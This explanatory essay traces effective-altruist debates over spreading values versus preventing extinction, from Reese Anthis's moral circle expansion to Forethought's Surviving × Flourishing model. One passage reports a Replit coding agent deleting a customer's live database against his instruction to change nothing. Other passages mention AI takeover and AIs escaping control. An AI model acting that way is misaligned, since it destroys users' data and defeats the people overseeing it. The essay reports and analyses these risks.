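Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, makes a related case for moral circle expansion, which is values spreading that aims to extend moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals and digital minds. Reese Anthis argues that few people hold a small moral circle as a deep value. People who eat chicken usually do so because they like the taste and the price, not because they care about excluding chickens. They may still have to give something up if the circle widens, at least until there are good substitutes, but this conflict is milder than the one over utilitronium, which many people would actively dislike.

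Dickens doubted that advocates should be so sure of their values. He believed he had reflected on his own more carefully than perhaps 99.9% of people. That still left about 7 million who had reflected as carefully, many of whom disagreed with him, so he expected more information to change his mind about some things. He was confident enough to promote concern for animals, but not to promote filling the universe with tiny happy beings, although he thought that was the best outcome. Like Tomasik, he made an exception for good arguments, which can help people who are able to judge them even when the conclusion is wrong.

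This should trouble Bob if he wants whatever a wiser version of himself would want. If he instead goes by what he cares about now, and would see a later change of mind as a loss, other people's disagreement gives him no reason to doubt his aims. He would still have the strategic reasons to cooperate.

Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker who posts as tylermjohn, described the whole enterprise more harshly in a 2025 online symposium for effective altruists. He wrote that trajectory changes, meaning efforts to improve the long-run future other than by preventing extinction, are "just longterm power grabs" by people with certain values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but roughly his own.

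John did not conclude that people should stop promoting their own values. He pointed out that very few people are trying to control the distant future, so changes that shift power only in the distant future avoid conflict with people who want power today. Such changes may be easier to achieve, but that doesn't make them cooperative, since many of the people who stand to lose don't exist yet and can't object. He also expected little from trade, because he wants stars and other people will want them too. Even so, he would like someone to build a "bargain solver", a tool that would let AI systems find the agreement that gives each group as much as possible of what it wants.

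### Paying for what everyone values

Bargaining is easier if people with different aims also have some in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get* (2026) explores how much they could gain by funding their shared aims together. A moral public good, such as poverty relief in distant countries or an end to factory farming, is something many people want for moral reasons.

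In the main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, perhaps hedonium or flourishing civilizations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

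But each owner would do best if everybody else switched, so this is the Emacs and Vi dilemma again with a million players. Forethought favors distributing power widely and letting governments tax people for the shared goods they vote for. Voluntary contracts look harder to arrange, since people could even modify their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and avoid paying. Reducing existential risk is a moral public good too, so taxes could fund it even if Bob and his friends spent their own time on advocacy.

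These deals would undermine the assumption that a future not run on Bob's values is nearly worthless to him. People who care mainly about private projects might agree to spend almost everything on something they all value. E, the value of such a future to Bob, would then depend on how much he values that shared good, and would stay tiny if he didn't value it at all. But if the shared good is flourishing lives and he rates them half as highly as utilitronium, E is close to 0.5, and he needs hundreds of thousands of converts instead of dozens to match the work on extinction.

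The size of the gain depends on assuming that people value twice as much of either good exactly twice as highly. People today behave more as if they set aside a fixed share of their budget for each kind of good, so a deal that made shared goods cheaper would not lead them to spend more on them. The deals also need many participants. A lone ruler with the preferences in the example would spend everything on simulations, and Bob would again have a low E.

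If the deals do work, Bob should change his campaign as well as his estimate. People who care only slightly about a good may end up providing a lot of it, so he could achieve more by persuading millions to care a little about utilitronium than by winning a few thousand devoted supporters. He would still be competing with other advocates over which good everyone comes to value.

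## How have effective altruists compared the two aims since?

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out where money and effort do the most good. In the decade after Tomasik's essay, some of them revisited his comparison between spreading values and reducing extinction risk, though few wanted utilitronium. They asked instead about values with wider appeal, such as concern for animals, and increasingly about AI.

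### Moral circle expansion or AI alignment?

In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment, the effort to make an advanced AI behave as its designers intend. He chose alignment for the comparison because it was probably effective altruists' favourite way of reducing extinction risk. He tentatively preferred moral circle expansion, citing Tomasik's point that most people already want to prevent extinction.

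Reese Anthis thought the future's expected value was close to zero. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he put the chance that concern will never reach all sentient beings, including strange digital minds, at roughly 5–30%. Our descendants might use such minds as workers, experimental subjects, or hostages against a rival who cares about them. If good and bad futures roughly cancel out, saving humanity adds little value on average, while turning a bad future into a good one is still just as valuable.

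He also compared how far each kind of work could move the future. Suppose the best future is worth 1, the worst −1 and extinction 0. Preventing extinction can move the future from 0 to 1 at most, while changing values could move it from −1 to 1, which is twice as far. Reese Anthis gave this difference little weight, since causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. An unaligned AI might also create suffering workers for its own purposes, in which case alignment has much the same range as changing values.

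Reese Anthis relied more on neglectedness, but he warned that the comparison depends on what counts as work on each cause. Animal Charity Evaluators and the charities it rated highest had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, while the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all alignment work that year came to about $6.6 million. By those figures, alignment was slightly more neglected. If mainstream animal campaigners such as PETA are included, alignment looks even more neglected. But widening the moral circle looks more neglected if only groups that pursue it for the sake of the far future count, because he knew of just one, his own Sentience Institute, compared with many working on alignment.

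Reese Anthis conceded that alignment was probably a little more tractable, because technical research tends to be easier than social change. He considered this the strongest argument against his own view.

Gregory Lewis, who had given the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that the post appeared, was not persuaded. He replied that wide moral concern among AI designers is not necessary for a good outcome, because designers who care nothing for animals might still build a system that learns values without copying their mistakes. He thought it was not sufficient either, since designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish or unreflective, or lose control of events in an arms race. Lewis also thought animal advocates were trying to persuade the wrong people, because if AI designers matter most, a petting zoo at DeepMind would do more good than abolishing factory farming.

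Lewis's first point doesn't settle the comparison, because something can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still greatly improve the odds. He accepted that an AI would be better if its designers were less prejudiced against other species, and doubted only that the effect was large enough to rival safety research. His second point depends on where an AI gets its values. One commenter noted that the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI to satisfy human preferences, and to count animals' interests only as far as people care about them. Under that design, the public's moral circle would matter a lot. Reese Anthis defended farm animal campaigns for other reasons. He thought factory farming resembled the futures he feared, in which society ignores vast numbers of beings, and he expected direct approaches to AI researchers to cause a backlash.

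Effective altruists also disagreed about whether humanity's survival is good in expectation. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that it is, partly because future people will probably use some of their power altruistically. Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that their arguments fall short, especially for people who give extra weight to suffering. If DiGiovanni is right, the case for working to prevent extinction is weak even for someone who thinks values are very hard to change.

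### Who pays to prevent extinction?

Tomasik and Reese Anthis both expected other people to fund work on reducing extinction risk. When Tomasik's essay reached LessWrong in 2013, a reader asked who these people were and what budget they had. Tomasik called it a good point and updated his essay with a fourth objection. He answered that work on biosecurity, nuclear proliferation and international hostility already reduces extinction risk, though it isn't labeled that way. He also predicted that spending on AI safety would rise as AIs got out of control and caused local harm. The reader thought that would be too late, since such an AI could copy itself onto every computer. Tomasik expected many slightly less than superhuman systems to cause havoc first.

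Spending has risen as he predicted, although before any disaster. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, many times what the whole alignment field had spent in 2016. Smaller failures followed, such as in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. That September, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, wrote that attention to AI safety and biological risks had grown a lot in a few years, and that "warning shots" could bring far more. Voters have been slower to respond. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken around the start of June, in which 27% thought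 AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

MacAskill tried to estimate how much people would pay if they took the danger seriously. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when deciding what to spend on safety. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, objected that officials use the figure for much smaller trade-offs, and that nobody can extrapolate from it to extinction. Rohin Shah, in a comment on MacAskill's post, questioned whether people would ever act on that willingness to pay. He pointed out that ageing has killed nearly everyone who escaped other causes of death, yet people spend more on their local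 sports teams than on research against it. The poll gives some support to Shah's view.

### The 2025 debate week

EA Forum members compared the two aims again in March 2025, during the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They voted on the statement that extra effort does more good by reducing "the chance of our extinction" than by increasing "the value of futures where we survive", each placing an icon on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organizer's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture rather than a count.

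A count would be hard to interpret because voters understood the statement differently. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if AIs killed every human and went on to build a civilization, that would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work would therefore count as improving futures, and he expected few people who understood the statement to vote for it. Only some voters followed the definition. William Kiely, for example, wrote in Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, that he had chosen to ignore it and voted for extinction work.

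The definition also affected estimates of the risk. At the Tremlett symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at far below 1% this century, because he could hardly imagine a catastrophe caused by AI that left no AIs. MacAskill guessed 1–5% for passing a point of no return, for instance if a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and no technological species ever evolved again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, said about 90%, because he doubted that the AIs left behind would count as life or matter morally.

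Voters who gave reasons often separated importance from tractability. In the Tremlett thread, a member posting as Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Tremlett worried that a vision of the future that looked unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, and he preferred extinction work because a wider range of moral views recommends it. Derek Shiller thought improving futures was more neglected, since few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile one. Another member answered that environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement are trying to do that. Shiller replied that they mostly assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years. When David Mathers wrote that he had "no idea" how to vote, DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for an impartial altruist.

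A member posting as jackva objected to the whole exercise, arguing that few projects clearly do one thing and not the other. This is a strong objection to how the organizers drew the line, since preventing an AI takeover could both save human lives and determine what fills the universe afterwards. It applies less to Tomasik's comparison, because a campaign for utilitronium and a stockpile of protective equipment against a pandemic have little in common.

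### Surviving and Flourishing

In August 2025 MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell drew the line elsewhere in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). They treat the expected value of the future as a product:

S × F

Surviving (S) is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. A takeover by AIs with worthless goals counts as a failure to survive, so much of the AI safety work that the debate week had put under better futures now falls under S.

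For example, they set S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the risk of catastrophe and in F's shortfall from its maximum. A 1% cut in the 20% risk of catastrophe raises S by 0.2 points and the value of the future by 0.0002. A 1% cut in F's 90-point shortfall raises F by 0.9 points and the value of the future by 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. They also give a range of other inputs.

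| S | F | Gain from one point of F, relative to one point of S | Gain from a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to a 1% cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Like Tomasik's formula, this is a product, so the larger percentage gain in a factor raises it more. One point is 10% of F but 1.25% of S. A hundredth of the shortfall is 9% of F, while a hundredth of the risk is 0.25% of S. The large ratios therefore show how much room each factor has to grow, but not how hard it is to increase either one. Tomasik addressed that difficulty directly by guessing what an organization could achieve.

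Forethought answers it by estimating neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. MacAskill and Trammell put the scale of the problem of poor futures at about 100 times that of not surviving. They think work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two differences roughly cancel. They conclude that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival.

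Their estimates imply much more than that. If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, the factor of 100 from scale remains, and an extra dollar should do about 100 times as much good when spent on Flourishing as on Surviving. Even with the smallest advantage from neglectedness and the largest penalty for tractability, it would do ten times as much good. For the two causes to be equally good, work on Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable, yet they argue that problems which seem tractable at all usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100. The cautious conclusion makes more sense if they don't fully trust the estimate of scale. If scale is only 1.9, the lowest ratio they give on the proportional measure they prefer, the combination least favourable to Flourishing makes Surviving about five times better.

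They are least sure about tractability. Concern about extinction may be latent and only need prompting, whereas better futures often require people to care about something new, which some will resist. For example, people may refuse to give AIs welfare rights out of self-interest. A single foundation can pay for bunkers or alignment research, but rules for dividing up space need international agreement. Work on better futures may also come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years. However, they recall once being very sceptical about work on AI takeover, which later grew into a field with dozens of organizations. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and advocates of work on AI takeover could appeal to people's fear of dying.

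Tomasik thought a rare value would be easy to spread because so few people had heard of it, while MacAskill and Trammell suspect that the lack of existing demand makes it hard. Neither essay contains data on how hard it is to change someone's mind about the far future.

### The value of a rescued world

Forethought gives another reason to favour F: worlds that would otherwise suffer a catastrophe probably have a low F anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. But 38 out of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so if someone prevents one, there is a 95% chance that they are in that world. F for the rescued world is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, which makes preventing the catastrophe worth about a fifth of what it would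 be if F were 10%.

However, F already assumes survival, which is evidence of a well-run world, so strictly F starts at about 12% in this example, and the fall is slightly steeper than the authors say. The larger uncertainty is whether danger and bad government go together so closely. MacAskill and Trammell mention a case where greater danger could accompany a better future. If computers need very little processing power to run powerful minds, an AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could also create more value with the same hardware. They think the first effect is stronger but call the matter debatable.

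### More than advocacy

The S × F model resembles Tomasik's P · U/N, but MacAskill's bibliography does not list Tomasik's essay. F is also much broader than U/N, which measures only how many people share Bob's aim. F rises with anything that makes a surviving civilization better. MacAskill's examples include preventing AI-enabled coups, deciding what legal rights AIs should have, governing deep space, and choosing the character of advanced AI systems.

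The last of these could bypass public opinion. Forethought recommends work on what AI should be aligned with, so that even a system that escaped human control would produce a good future. A few people inside an AI company might affect what AI is aligned with more than a mass movement could. Work on values and work on alignment, the two options Reese Anthis and Lewis argued over, partly overlap because someone has to decide which values an aligned system will have.

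Bob could not simply cite the model in support of his campaign, either. MacAskill is wary of plans that rest on a narrow picture of the ideal future. He favours "viatopia", a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can thrive, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. A large estimate for Flourishing therefore supports utilitronium only if one already shares Bob's values. Under those values, F is tiny and his campaign is one of the few things that would raise it.

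### Replies to the model

Seth Herd, responding to MacAskill, thought it far too optimistic to treat survival as nearly assured. He argued that people who spend longest on the problem of aligning superhuman AI tend to become more pessimistic, and almost always put the chance of disaster far above 10%. Another member doubted that this pattern exists, since people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to stay in the field and publish their views. But the model still favors raising F even when the risk is high. If F is 10% and the risk of catastrophe is 50%, raising F by one percentage point is worth as much as raising S by five, and a 1% cut in F's shortfall is worth nine times a 1% cut in the risk. With F still at 10%, the two aims become equal only when the risk reaches 90%, which is Colbourn's figure.

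Another critic objected that surviving this century is not enough, because later disasters could still end civilization. MacAskill answered that later risks reduce the value of both options by the same proportion. That is correct if, as the model assumes, nothing done now affects those risks.

Ben West raised the more practical difficulty that it is hard to find projects that reliably improve the future. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon so outnumber humans that humans would lose power. Preventing extinction seemed to him one of the more dependable ways to help. MacAskill accepted that any particular attempt to promote Flourishing might backfire.

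In February 2026, Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who now works for Forethought, defended the model in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. The blogger guessed that only about ten people specifically try to make a near-best future more likely over billions of years. The post's example assumes a 10% risk of extinction, a 10% chance of a near-best future for survivors, and a value 1% as high for any other future they might have. The post equates the loss from extinction with a 1.9% fall in the odds of a near-best future. The correct figure is about 1.2 percentage points, which makes the argument slightly stronger than the post claimed. But the example only measures how much value is missing. The post's case that an eleventh person would recover any of it rests on a list of proposals, such as expiry dates for international agreements that AIs will enforce, and on the hope that a neglected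 field still has easy gains.

The movement's discussions moved further in this direction in 2026. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, the EA Forum's organizer prepared a debate for late March on whether a future in which AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings. Reese Anthis had asked a similar question eight years before. In April MacAskill (2026) reposted *Supplement* for a week of discussion on better futures.

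Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed in May that people concerned with the far future had shifted towards risks from AI other than extinction, with little public discussion of why. She suggested as reasons that alignment had come to look more promising, that AI was advancing quickly, and that people had become worried about how the United States is governed. She also thought that social influences within the movement could explain the shift, and was unsure how much it should change her own mind. In the S × F model, her reasons do not all favour the same aim. If alignment is going well, S is higher and there is more to gain from raising F. Rapid progress in AI brings any lock-in closer, but it also leaves a field of about ten people less time to achieve anything first.
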